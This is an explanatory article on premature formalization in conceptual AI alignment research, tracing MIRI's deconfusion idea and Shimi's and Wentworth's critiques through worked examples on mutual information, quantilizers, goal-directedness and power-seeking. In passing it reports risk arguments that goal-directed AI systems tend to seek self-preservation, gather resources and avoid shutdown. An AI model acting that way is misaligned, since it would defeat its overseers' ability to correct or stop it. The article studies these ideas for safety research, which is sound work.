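# Premature formalization in conceptual AI alignment research

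## Deconfusion, formalization and where the warning comes from

In AI safety research, premature formalization means adopting a mathematical definition of a concept before anyone understands the concept well enough to tell whether the definition fits it. A handful of researchers began warning against this around 2021. They were concerned about terms like "goal", "agent" and "optimization", which are central to arguments about advanced AI but still have no generally accepted definitions. They warned that someone who writes down a formula for "goal" too early will go on to study the formula, and may prove true things about it, without answering the question that prompted the work.

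AI alignment is the field that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. One typical failure, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda, is a model that does well on its training objective and then acts unsafely in a different setting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has worked on the theoretical side of this problem for many years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded MIRI, started the discussion site LessWrong in the late 2000s, according to *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (Reason, 2021). The Alignment Forum is LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, and many posts appear on both.

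The warning applies only to the part of alignment research usually called conceptual, a name that comes from Adam Shimi. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (Shimi, 2021) divides the field in two. Applied alignment research tests ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment questions. Conceptual alignment research works out what ideas such as deception, abstraction and power-seeking mean, and looks for approaches to the problems this work uncovers. The same person can do both kinds of research. Shimi thought the field needed both, because conceptual work alone would produce an abstract understanding with no means of acting on it in time, and applied work alone would produce skilled builders with no principled idea of what to be careful of.

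Shimi judged that by 2021 applied work had far outgrown conceptual work in researchers, publications and prestige, although seven years earlier MIRI had been "pretty much the whole field". Applied work fits inside machine learning, so the field's conferences publish it and universities teach the skills it needs. Conceptual work had little of that support. Reflection on what "goal" means is also harder to check than an experiment, which can visibly fail, or a proof, which a reader can verify line by line. That difficulty is a good part of why mathematics is so tempting in conceptual work.

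### What MIRI meant by deconfusion

MIRI calls the clarifying work deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, set out the idea in a research update that several staff members wrote and he endorsed. Deconfusing a topic means reaching the point where people can think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page, last edited in May 2026, still defines the term with that phrase.

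Soares's first example is infinity. A ten-year-old may ask how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. Done naively, the subtraction gives 8 = 0. Soares says the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor resolved the confusion by defining two infinite collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over on either side. If one adds eight new items to the front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the longer list still pairs with the old one, because the new items can be matched with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8. So 8 plus infinity is infinity, for an infinity of this kind. The subtraction fails because "infinity minus infinity" has no single value. Removing one infinite collection from another may leave nothing, eight things or infinitely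 many, depending on which members are removed.

At twenty, Soares no longer found any of this confusing, though he doesn't claim to have been Cantor's equal. Once someone has done the hard work of deconfusion, a student can learn the result from a course.

The other example is the discussion of AI risk itself. In 1998, Soares writes, even serious people who talked about the risks of advanced AI kept returning to the same points, such as that the economy was already superintelligent or that one could always unplug the machine. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could skip most of that by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares adds that machine learning scientists began to take the topic seriously only after its main proponents had clarified their own concepts, and suspects they had been right to sense nonsense before then.

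In the update, Soares admitted that "optimization" and "aiming" were still confused terms, and that explaining them without talking nonsense would take care. This mattered because MIRI expected advanced AI to exert enormous optimizing power on the world, and greater power has to be aimed more precisely. The confusion would not stop anyone from building such a system. Evolution produced human brains without a model of the process, and those brains ended up pursuing things that only correlated with reproductive success, such as sweet food.

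In one passage, Soares illustrates the confusion by trying to say what it means to reason about the real world. Chess and Go programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo seem safe in one respect however much computing power they get, because they reason about a board and not about the world. One possible definition is that the possibilities a system considers must literally include reality as it is, but ancient humans reasoned perfectly well about the world with no notion that physical equations describe it. Another is that the system must build internal models that represent the whole of reality in miniature, but then it is hard to say why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits should count and a chessboard should not. Soares stops there and suspects that the questions themselves are confused. Both definitions fail within a few lines, and little work is lost because they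 are still in words and no one has proved any theorems about them.

### How formalization differs

To formalize a concept is to state it as a mathematical definition from which one can prove theorems. Cantor's work on infinity brought both formalization and deconfusion, but either can occur without the other. The improvement in how people talked about AI risk after 1998 led to a book of prose. Soares also counts the distillation of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics from Newton's laws as a historical case of deconfusion. Newton's laws were already mathematical, so physicists had a working formal theory for about a century before Lagrange recast it in a clearer form.

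MIRI's own list of its achievements also mixes informal and formal results. It includes the understanding that accidents with AI are an important risk, and logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. But Soares says only that logical induction gives a clue about why people use the word "probably" in mathematics.

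In two of Soares's cases, intuition produced useful results before anyone had formalized the subject. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition he could write down only as hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read that work, invented a formal language for it and, according to Soares, expressed it in three lines. Archimedes used intuition to reach useful results in both integral and differential calculus nearly two thousand years before calculus became a simple formal method that one person could teach another.

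Soares tells these stories in praise of the mathematics, writing that the eventual formalization, together with the accurate transfer of ideas that came with it, "allowed the fields to begin building properly and quickly". The 2018 update never states the later warning, but it lends it some support, because Faraday got a very long way without equations and this gave Maxwell something worth formalizing. That support is weaker than it looks. By Soares's account, Faraday went without equations because Faraday was unable to formalize the intuition, not out of prudence. And nobody in either story adopts a bad definition early and is set back by it, which is the kind of case that would test the warning.

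Readers, including Shimi, have nonetheless attributed strong views about mathematics to MIRI. In an appendix to the August 2021 post, Shimi disputed an older MIRI essay by Luke Muehlhauser, which proposed that alignment should go from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, as the study of causality had through the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Shimi answered that most of the field had given up hope of "formalizing all of philosophy" and then implementing the result, and that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected in the comments that the essay had not proposed formalizing all of philosophy. He said that Pearl's theory was itself a case of deconfusion and that MIRI's early mathematical programme had always aimed at deconfusion too, though MIRI had done "a terrible job of articulating this".

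Shimi admitted exaggerating and made the narrower complaint that newcomers, including Shimi, had come away from MIRI's work believing they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute at all. I think this is the better complaint. Shimi also pointed out that MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had since questioned some of Pearl's assumptions, so even a celebrated formalization may need reworking.

Many of these researchers still aim to write formal definitions, and they disagree more about when to do so than about whether to. *Deconfusion*, an undated introduction to agent foundations (the theoretical study of what a reasoning agent is), describes people who have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but who have not succeeded because they are still too confused about how to think about the matter.

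### Who gave the warning, and when

In March 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a post on ad-hoc mathematical definitions, which satisfy their author's reasons for them no better than many other definitions would. Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* followed on 5 August 2021. A few weeks later, in the LessWrong comments under Shimi's post of 30 August, a reader offered "premature" as an unkind name for formalization that does not perfectly capture what people wanted to talk about. In July 2022 Wentworth wrote in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* that some people "operationalize prematurely", meaning that they settle too soon on a definition precise enough to measure, compute or prove things with. In September 2022 Abram Demski of MIRI wrote in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that while key concepts remain confused, the problems of alignment are "best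 stated informally to allow for multiple possible formalizations".

Only *Traps of Formalization* is about the warning itself. In it, Shimi calls formalization an invaluable tool but objects to the belief, often unconscious, that only the formalization matters and that researchers should get to "real math" as fast as possible. The post describes two traps: becoming attached to one's own formula, and applying mathematicians' standards where they do not belong. Wentworth's March 2021 post discusses at length what makes a definition good or bad, but barely discusses when to formalize.

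The other warnings are passing remarks. Demski's is a parenthetical in a post about a method for testing plans. Wentworth's 2022 sentence is paired with one about people who make the opposite mistake of staying abstract and never operationalizing, and so miss most of the value. The reader who introduced the word "premature" was defending formalization, and held that a complete deconfusion will almost by definition lead to a natural formal statement. Wentworth (2024) returned to the point in a disclaimer in *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, saying that choosing a mathematical definition often takes some conceptual work first.

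These researchers also discussed their ideas with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion separately. Shimi thanks Wentworth and Garrabrant for the discussions behind *Traps of Formalization*, and reports that Wentworth's post on ad-hoc definitions grew out of an exchange about a faulty definition of Shimi's.

### Three claims in one

The warning is really three claims, and someone could accept any of them while rejecting the others.

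Early definitions are often wrong, which one can check case by case by looking for a situation where the formula's result doesn't match the concept. Such errors are not very alarming by themselves. For example, Soares's two attempts to define what it means to reason about the real world were both wrong and did no harm.

One claim is that researchers find wrong definitions hard to give up. The evidence so far is mostly their own testimony. Shimi admits to getting attached to "any cool formalization we build". Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, warns in *Math that clicks* that going from intuition to mathematics can "anchor you on partial answers and amplify confirmation bias". Such testimony is good evidence that researchers get attached to wrong definitions, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how long they take to recover.

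Even if first definitions tend to be wrong and tend to stick, it does not follow that waiting would do better. A researcher who accepts both claims might instead write five definitions and throw four away. To show that waiting is better, one would have to compare it with this approach and account for what would be lost by delaying. Soares wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential", because MIRI thought dangerous AI might arrive before the confusions were gone. But Shimi used the same worry to argue that there was probably no time to formalize everything, so a deadline does not settle the matter in favour of early mathematics. Archimedes can be cited for either side, since his intuitions were good enough to do useful work but hardly anyone could build on them for nearly two thousand years.

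## How a definition can fit the examples and miss the concept

A definition can agree with every example its author thought of and still fail in the case that matters. Wentworth's *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* (2021) explains how this happens, using information as its example, a concept for which mathematicians have had a good definition since the 1940s.

### Squared correlation and the secret messages

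In Wentworth's story, someone in the early twentieth century wants to measure how much information one variable contains about another, such as how much a noisy reading reveals about an engine's true temperature. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of the correlation coefficient. It is zero when there is no information, and when it is one, one variable completely determines the other. It is also symmetric and easy to calculate. Engineers at Bell Telephone later build a secure communication system for the military, designing it so that the visible signal has zero correlation with the secret message. A few years later, a colonel complains that the enemy has been reading the messages. Claude Shannon, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposes a different measure, mutual information, and the leak stops once the engineers make that zero instead.

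When a reader asked for a reference, Wentworth confirmed that the Bell story is invented. The reader thought it a bit dangerous to draw conclusions from fiction. That worry is fair for claims about how often people choose bad measures, because an invented case is no evidence of frequency. But the claim that zero correlation can hide a complete leak is mathematical, and four numbers are enough to check it.

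Let X be -2, -1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, and let Y = X². Suppose the enemy sees X and the secret is Y. The correlation of two variables is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and the covariance is E[XY] - E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average. Here:

- E[X] = (-2 - 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0
- E[Y] = (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5
- E[XY] = (-8 - 1 + 1 + 8)/4 = 0

The covariance is 0 - 0 × 2.5 = 0, so the squared correlation is also 0. Yet the enemy can recover the secret every time by squaring what they see.

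Mutual information is how many fewer bits it takes, on average, to communicate Y if the receiver already knows X. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X). The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to communicate Y, where an outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, and H(Y|X) is the average still needed when the receiver knows X. Since Y is 1 or 4 with equal chance, H(Y) is 1 bit. A receiver who knows X needs no more bits, so H(Y|X) is 0. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, which means X reveals the whole secret.

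Correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and the two halves of this U-shaped curve cancel out. Correlation does much better on the examples people usually think of first. *Correlation and Mutual Information* (Krafft, 2013) explains that for two variables with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ, the mutual information is -½ log₂(1 - ρ²) bits. A stronger correlation, positive or negative, then always means more information, and zero correlation means no information. For such variables, 1 bit corresponds to a squared correlation of exactly 0.75, but in the four-number example it corresponds to a squared correlation of 0. Someone who tried correlation only on well-behaved instruments would have found nothing wrong with it.

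Wentworth calls squared correlation a proxy, a quantity that tracks the intended concept in ordinary cases but not under pressure, which in the story comes from an enemy looking for whatever the engineers overlooked. The engineers could try to patch the proxy by requiring that functions such as X² and sin Y also be uncorrelated. Including X² would catch the leak above, but there would always be more functions to add. One reader noticed that requiring *every* function of X to be uncorrelated with every function of Y is the same as requiring zero mutual information.

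### Reasons as equations

Wentworth's diagnosis rests on an analogy from Shimi, in which the reasons for a definition are like a set of equations and the definition is like a solution to them. If only one definition satisfies the reasons, then anything else people rightly believe about the concept must also hold for that definition. If many do, the chosen definition is ad hoc, and there is little basis for expecting it to behave like the concept in new cases, because the concept may correspond to one of the others.

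To show that correlation is ad hoc, Wentworth offers two other formulas that are supposed to meet the same "two criteria": the squared correlation of e^X with e^Y, and the squared correlation of X² with sin Y + 2Y - 3. The post lists three properties, and he presumably means the two about values of zero and one.

Both formulas meet the first two properties. If X and Y are independent, any function of X is independent of any function of Y, so the value is zero. A value of one means the transformed variables lie on a straight line. Since e^Y and sin Y + 2Y - 3 both always increase with Y, knowing X then fixes Y. The third property, symmetry, rules out the second formula but not the first, or the infinitely many others that apply the same increasing function to both variables.

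A reader doubted this because, if X and Y are the same variable, spread evenly between 0 and 1, ordinary squared correlation gives 1 and most transformed versions give less. That is true, but the property on the list requires only that a value of one mean perfect information, not that perfect information give a value of one. Ordinary squared correlation fails that second requirement too. On the four numbers, it gives 0, while the version with e^X and e^Y gives about 0.14 and the version with X² gives 1. The same reasons therefore support answers ranging from no information to perfect information.

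Shannon's reason, the number of bits saved, leaves no such freedom. With a couple of approximations, Wentworth says, it determines the formula completely.

But a list of reasons can single out one definition and still be the wrong list. Bell (1962) discusses seven postulates that Alfréd Rényi proposed for any measure of dependence between two variables. Of the measures Rényi considered, only maximal correlation met all seven. It is the highest correlation that any function of one variable can have with any function of the other. Like mutual information, it is zero only when the variables are independent, so requiring it to be zero would have protected the messages equally well. But the two measures can differ greatly when some information leaks. If a signal reveals one bit of a message perfectly and nothing else, the maximal correlation is 1 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it reveals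 a thousand independent random bits, each with a 5% chance of error, the maximal correlation is only 0.9 but the mutual information is about 714 bits. Anyone who cares how much of the message has leaked needs mutual information, but Rényi's postulates would have led them to choose maximal correlation.

A definition can also look ad hoc only because nobody in the conversation has mentioned the best reason for it. Another reader complained that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is an arbitrary measure of spread, since one could as well use the average absolute distance. The answer was that the variances of independent variables add when the variables are summed, and determine how spread out a large sum will be. For example, a variable that is 1 or -1 with equal chance has an average absolute distance of 1, and so does a variable that is 0 half the time and 2 or -2 a quarter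 of the time each. But their variances are 1 and 2, so sums of a hundred independent copies have standard deviations of 10 and about 14. Calling a definition ad hoc is therefore a criticism of the reasons given for it, and the definition itself may be fine.

### Rigour, and reading the concept back

Whether a definition captures the concept has little to do with how rigorous it is. Correlation has a rigorous definition and plenty of theorems. In the comments, a reader compared ad-hoc definitions with infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities that Newton and Leibniz used in calculus without a proper foundation. Mathematicians later replaced them with limits, and Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous only in the 1960s. Wentworth disagreed with the comparison. He thought infinitesimals had been *less* ad hoc than limits, at least at first, because they matched the intuitive idea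 better. On this view, someone can have the right formula before anyone knows how to justify the rules for using it.

Alex Turner's *Math that clicks* proposes a related test: whether a reader who knows the concept could recover it from the mathematics alone. Turner's example is "gaining information". One candidate definition is that you gain information about a hypothesis when its probability goes up. This fits learning a friend's address or memorizing facts for a history class, but someone who saw only the formula would take it for a measure of growing confidence. The definition fails when people learn something that makes them less sure, as when Mercury's orbit turned out not to fit Newton's theory. If a physicist's confidence in Newton's theory fell from 0.99 to 0.6, the formula would give an information gain of -0.39.

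Turner recommends writing down the properties a quantity must have and proving that only one definition satisfies them. For the information in an event, the properties are that more probable events carry less information, that information is never negative, that a certain event carries none, and that the information from independent events adds up. Together these give log(1/p), where p is the event's probability, up to the choice of units. The proof can't show that the properties are the right ones, but it lets people who disagree argue about one property at a time.

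Reading the concept back from the notation can still miss part of the definition. Turner described a contraction as a function that brings points closer together. A reader objected that a contraction must shrink every distance by at least some fixed factor. For numbers from 1 upwards, the function x + 1/x brings every pair of points closer together, but it increases every number, so no point stays where it is. A true contraction on the same numbers must leave some point where it is. The picture Turner took from the notation was right, but too loose to support that theorem.

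### True names

Wentworth's 2022 post *Why Agent Foundations?* calls a mathematical formulation a "true name" if it still matches its concept when someone optimizes for it very hard. The post describes an obvious plan for aligning an AI, which is to have people label outcomes as good or bad and train the system to pursue the good ones. Things that look good to people mostly are good in daily life, but a powerful system optimizing for what looks good will find the exceptions. This is Goodhart's law, that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes a target. Wentworth illustrates it with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and heavy useless ones when they rewarded weight.

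Wentworth disputes the common conclusion that every measure must eventually fail like this. He uses a new version of the Bell example, in which a device leaks a radio signal. If the designers ensure only that the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal signals, an adversary can use more complicated statistics to extract them. If they ensure zero mutual information, the radio signal contains no information about the internal signals. Wentworth wants equally reliable definitions of optimization, goals and abstraction. He proposes testing a definition by showing, by proof and by experiment, that systems satisfying it also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

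Readers found two gaps in the radio example. One was that zero mutual information with each signal separately is not enough. Suppose the device's electricity use depends on a random bit, and the radio signal shows whether that bit matches a bit of the secret key. Neither signal alone reveals anything about the key, but together they reveal that bit of it. The definition still detects this leak when applied to both signals together, because their joint mutual information with the key is 1 bit. But whatever definition they use, the designers still have to think of measuring the electricity use.

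The other gap was that no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If two fair coins are tossed three times each and both land heads, heads, tails, a naive estimate gives 0.92 bits of shared information. Wentworth answered that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. If a proxy is never off by more than ε, picking the option with the highest proxy value loses at most 2ε, since the chosen option may be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε. Goodhart's law causes harm where the proxy is far off. This answer explains why approximations are acceptable, but not how designers would find out that theirs was good.

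### A leak that nobody can use

Mutual information has its own weakness because it ignores how hard a calculation is. A cryptographic hash is a function that anyone can compute but nobody knows how to reverse. If someone picks a 256-bit secret at random and publishes its hash, the mutual information between the secret and the hash is close to 256 bits, even though in practice nobody can recover any of the secret from the hash.

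So squared correlation misses real leaks, and mutual information counts leaks that no one can exploit. A reader of Wentworth's post suggested keeping track of the direction in which a formalism errs. For secret messages, mutual information errs on the safe side, but requiring it to be zero would rule out nearly all ordinary encryption. Shannon proved that such perfect secrecy requires a random key at least as long as the message. Ordinary encryption protects long messages with short keys, and it works only because real enemies have limited computing power.

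In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to repair classical information theory's assumption of unlimited computation. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games using only the rules and practice against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so the theory implies that the trained network contains hardly any information, which seems absurd.

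Their remedy divides the information in a dataset into two parts, relative to an observer with a given amount of computing power. Time-bounded entropy is the part that looks random to this observer. Epiplexity is the structure the observer can learn, and it equals the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within the computing limit. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for anyone who lacks the seed. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

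Finzi and colleagues designed the measure for choosing training data. It doesn't measure how much one variable reveals about another, so it wouldn't replace mutual information in the Bell story. But it counts against Wentworth's confidence in uniqueness. Shannon's reasons determined a single formula but left out the observer's computing power, which turned out to matter for both encryption and machine learning.

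### Whether a right definition always exists

In 2022, Shimi raised a more general doubt in the comments on Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*. Wentworth had written that most of a project's value lies in finding the right operationalization of a vague concept. Shimi answered that there isn't always a right one. Wentworth replied that when there isn't, this usually means "the concepts involved were fundamentally confused in the first place".

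The history of randomness, which Finzi and colleagues retell, offers some support to both Wentworth and Shimi. Mathematicians first tried to call a sequence random if it passed every statistical test. No sequence can, because one of the tests is whether it differs from that same sequence. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf allowed only tests that a computer program could carry out. Cryptographers later allowed only tests that finish in a reasonable time. The output of a good pseudorandom generator passes the cryptographers' tests but isn't random in Martin-Löf's sense, because a short program produces it. Wentworth could say that "random" was a confused word until people specified who was doing the testing, and Shimi could say that two good definitions survive and the choice depends on the problem. *Justifying definitions in mathematics* (Werndl 2009) studied definitions of randomness in the theory of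 long-run behaviour in dynamical systems, and identified three common ways of justifying definitions besides the one philosophers had concentrated on. Justification by conditions, which resembles Wentworth's method, is only one of the three.

When a reader of the 2021 post asked why only one measure should fit, Wentworth replied that the reasons may pick out a whole family of definitions, as an equation can describe a sphere, so long as the intuition was about that family. The mistake is to want a circle, have reasons that describe only a sphere, and choose a circle on it at random.

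His reply to Shimi is harder to test. If every failure to find a right definition counts as evidence of confusion, no failure can count against the belief that one exists. The word "usually" allows for exceptions but gives no way to recognize them. Another reader granted that agency can probably be made precise, since human brains already have it, but wanted researchers in each field to say why they expect a *simple* formalization there. That seems a reasonable request, since the search could take years.

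### A guarantee without a true name

Demski objects that useful mathematics doesn't have to consist of true names at all. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he says the true-names idea isn't exactly wrong but "sounds like magic", and he finds it restrictive. His counterexample is the quantilizer, an AI system design by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer works. It starts with a base distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top slice of the distribution, say the top 1%, whereas a maximizer would take the best action available. Since this makes any action at most 100 times as likely as before, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution leads to catastrophe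 one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000, even if every catastrophic action ranks near the top.

The guarantee weakens as the slice gets thinner. With the top 0.01%, the same bound is one in 100, and at the extreme the quantilizer becomes a maximizer with no useful bound. Demski points out that quantilizers aren't true names, because they fail under too much optimization, though the theory specifies exactly how much is too much.

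Quantilizers aren't ad hoc. MIRI notes that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep expected harm equally low. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely as before, sampling from the top 1% of actions gives the highest expected utility. So a definition can follow from its reasons, as Wentworth wanted in 2021, and still fail under unlimited optimization pressure, which in 2022 he wanted definitions to withstand.

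In practice, the bound is only as good as the base distribution, and Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A risk of one in 10,000 per choice, taken independently a thousand times, adds up to nearly 10%. But for anyone worried about formalizing too early, the theorem's most useful feature may be that it holds for any cost that is never negative, so Taylor could prove it without first defining a catastrophe.

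## Why a poor definition stays in use

A definition that fails to capture its concept does little harm if its author drops it as soon as someone finds the fault. Shimi and Wentworth each describe reasons why the author may keep using it.

### When the formula becomes the subject

Shimi uses the term "obsessive formalization" for the habit of rushing from a muddled discussion to an ad-hoc formula and then studying the formula. He has felt the temptation himself. An informal argument seems to clarify a great deal until a colleague finds a weak point or disputes what a term means, and then there is almost nothing to show for the work. In theoretical computer science, where Shimi did his PhD, a proof stays valid whatever colleagues later say. Going back to equations is a relief, which makes it easy to forget to check whether they fit the concept.

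Mathematics won't show that a definition fits its concept badly, because someone could prove theorems about squared correlation for years without meeting a contradiction. The evidence has to come from the intuitions and applications that prompted the definition, and Shimi thinks people who rush to formalize stop consulting them. In the comments on *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he warned that researchers can become so attached to a "neat operationalization" that they no longer see what it leaves out. A reader compared this to the McNamara fallacy, named after the US defence secretary whose critics accused him of judging the Vietnam War by whatever was easy to count.

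The other trap Shimi describes is judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics, such as complexity, elegance and generality. In his experience, most deconfusion needs only graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. He allows one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that uses measure theory and functional analysis. Advanced mathematics may be more useful later, for studying a simple definition, as number theorists use complex analysis to study simple statements about whole numbers. Shimi would give up elegance whenever keeping it means losing a crucial detail of the concept. He also sees little point in extending a definition to every topological space if only Euclidean space will ever come up.

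Elegance seems the most likely of these standards to keep a wrong definition in use, because repairs tend to be ugly. For example, adding conditions on X² and sin Y to squared correlation catches more leaks but makes the measure messier. Shimi doubts that excessive generality does much damage to published work.

### Choosing the parts in advance

People can also commit themselves before they write any definition, by assuming what a system's basic parts are. Wentworth calls this assuming an ontology, and his example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Some researchers analyse the graph of which computations feed into which. Others analyse directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' outputs, or break the network's weight matrices into simpler pieces. Wentworth warns that people who use one approach will typically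 miss structure that another would reveal.

For example, suppose a toy network has one neuron that outputs d + o and another that outputs d - o, where d is 1 if a picture contains a dog, o is 1 if the scene is outdoors, and each is otherwise 0. If the first neuron outputs 1, the picture may show a dog indoors or an outdoor scene with no dog. If the second outputs 0, the picture may have both features or neither. But the sum of the two outputs is 2d, which depends only on whether there is a dog. Someone who sorts single neurons into clusters will get clusters, because clustering algorithms always return some, but may never find the dog feature.

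Wentworth would rather derive the ontology. One way is to change a single thing that people recognize in the training environment and see what changes in the trained network. Another is to argue that a particular ontology is right and then test the argument. His example is his own Telephone Theorem, which predicts that mutual information approaches a limit along a long chain of local interactions. Both options still involve assumptions, since the experimenter has to decide what to change and how to compare networks, but an experiment can at least provide evidence against the choice of parts.

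### Shimi's measure of goal-directedness

All this explains how researchers might get stuck, and a few well-documented cases give some idea of whether they do. In early 2021, Shimi proposed a way to describe how goal-directed a system is from its behaviour alone. He imagined a finite set of simulated environments and a researcher who knows everything the system would do in all of them. A goal specifies which states to reach in each environment, and it must be simpler than the system's own program, which excludes the trivial goal "whatever states this program ends up in". Each goal gets four numbers between 0 and 1:

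- Complexity depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the goal.
- Generalization is how often the system reaches the goal, with a deduction for goals that random behaviour would soon reach.
- Efficiency is the number of steps the best policy needs, divided by the number the system takes.
- Explainability is how closely the system's actions match those favoured by a policy trained to reach the goal.

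Shimi used the term "sufficient statistics for goal-directedness" for these together with a measure of how well a simple mechanical model predicts the system. Wentworth objected that a sufficient statistic keeps all the information in the data that bears on a question, as a sample's mean and variance do for someone estimating a normal distribution. Shimi had argued that his numbers were relevant, but had not argued that they captured everything relevant.

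Wentworth also found a fault in the explainability formula. The formula subtracts the value of the action the system took from the value of the best action, then divides the result by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system takes one worth 8, the shortfall is 2/10, or 0.2. Adding 90 to every value doesn't change which actions the goal favours, but it reduces the shortfall to 2/100, or 0.02. So the same goal seems to explain the same behaviour ten times better.

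Shimi first replied that he had no argument for sufficiency but that making the claim would help further research. Wentworth answered that the numbers were proxies and would break down under optimization, and Shimi agreed after a private conversation. By August, Shimi was citing the episode as his own example of obsessive formalization. The error is clear, but he gave up the claim within months, so the episode is weak evidence that wrong definitions are hard to abandon.

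Shimi did lose time, but in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* he blames his earlier view that researchers should clarify goal-directedness by starting from philosophical intuitions rather than from its applications, such as the arguments about AI risk that rely on it. He writes that this view led him to follow tangents without being able to tell whether they mattered, and to miss research directions that even a quick look at the applications would have suggested. For example, the arguments about AI risk hold that goal-directed systems tend to acquire subgoals such as self-preservation. Shimi concluded that a system with low goal-directedness shouldn't have such subgoals at all, which gives a test for any proposed definition. His earlier view was about method and stated in prose, so staying informal would not have prevented the mistake.

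In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his ideas from the previous year "confused and confusing" but still thought that a definition should specify a range of behaviours. His formula did not stop others from trying to formalize goal-directedness. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a different formal measure and give algorithms for computing it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

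### Utility as a function of whole worlds

A definition may last longer if hardly anyone has written it down. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against a view he calls reductive utility. He couldn't recall seeing anyone defend it in print but suspected many people partly assumed it. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's preferences are a function that gives each world a number, which a computer must be able to calculate to any desired accuracy.

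These assumptions are more restrictive than they look. If the universe consists of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, its utility function must include a way to recognize beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Requiring computability also rules out some very simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility for pressing a button on any day it likes, and -10 if it never does. A program that calculates a world's utility has to search through the days for a press. If the agent never presses the button, the program searches forever, because no finite number of days without a press proves that none will come.

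Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which assigns probabilities and values to events, such as "I press the button this week", and doesn't require complete worlds to exist. If an event can happen in several mutually exclusive ways, its value must be the average of their values, weighted by probability.

The button then causes no trouble. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing it, and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to pressing it on day one, two, three and so on. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 10 = 0. If day one passes without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the expected utility falls to about -3.3. After a second day without a press, they are 4/5 and -6. The agent can calculate all of this without knowing whether it will ever press the button, though Demski notes that it would in fact press at once.

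One reviewer on LessWrong thought the case for switching was weak. The reviewer agreed that agents shouldn't have to state their preferences in terms of quarks, but said that Jeffrey-Bolker offers only a hint of a solution and that infra-Bayesian work had found one that keeps a utility function. The reviewer also changed the button example so that the agent picks a random computer program at the start and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability of a press on any particular day is computable, but the probability that the agent ever presses is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute. So valuing events doesn't always make the calculation possible. Demski conceded that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration", since someone could keep utility as a function of worlds and drop only the requirement that it be computable.

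The best evidence that reductive utility influenced anyone's thinking comes from another review, by Ben Pace of the LessWrong team. Pace had held the view and used it as key background when discussing Bayesian reasoning, and felt dread on reading the post. This fits Wentworth's worry about an assumed ontology well, though Pace doesn't mention any research that the view spoiled. It fits the warning about premature formalization less well, because Demski says that Jeffrey had most of these insights several decades earlier, so people who held the reductive view could have read about a better formalism that already existed.

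### Optimal policies and power

Alex Turner, who proved theorems about power-seeking, is the clearest example of an author who regrets a formal choice. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others had argued informally that AI systems with very different goals would tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to formalize this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states in which the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. In place of "highly intelligent agents", they studied optimal policies, which always act to collect the most reward possible.

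They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

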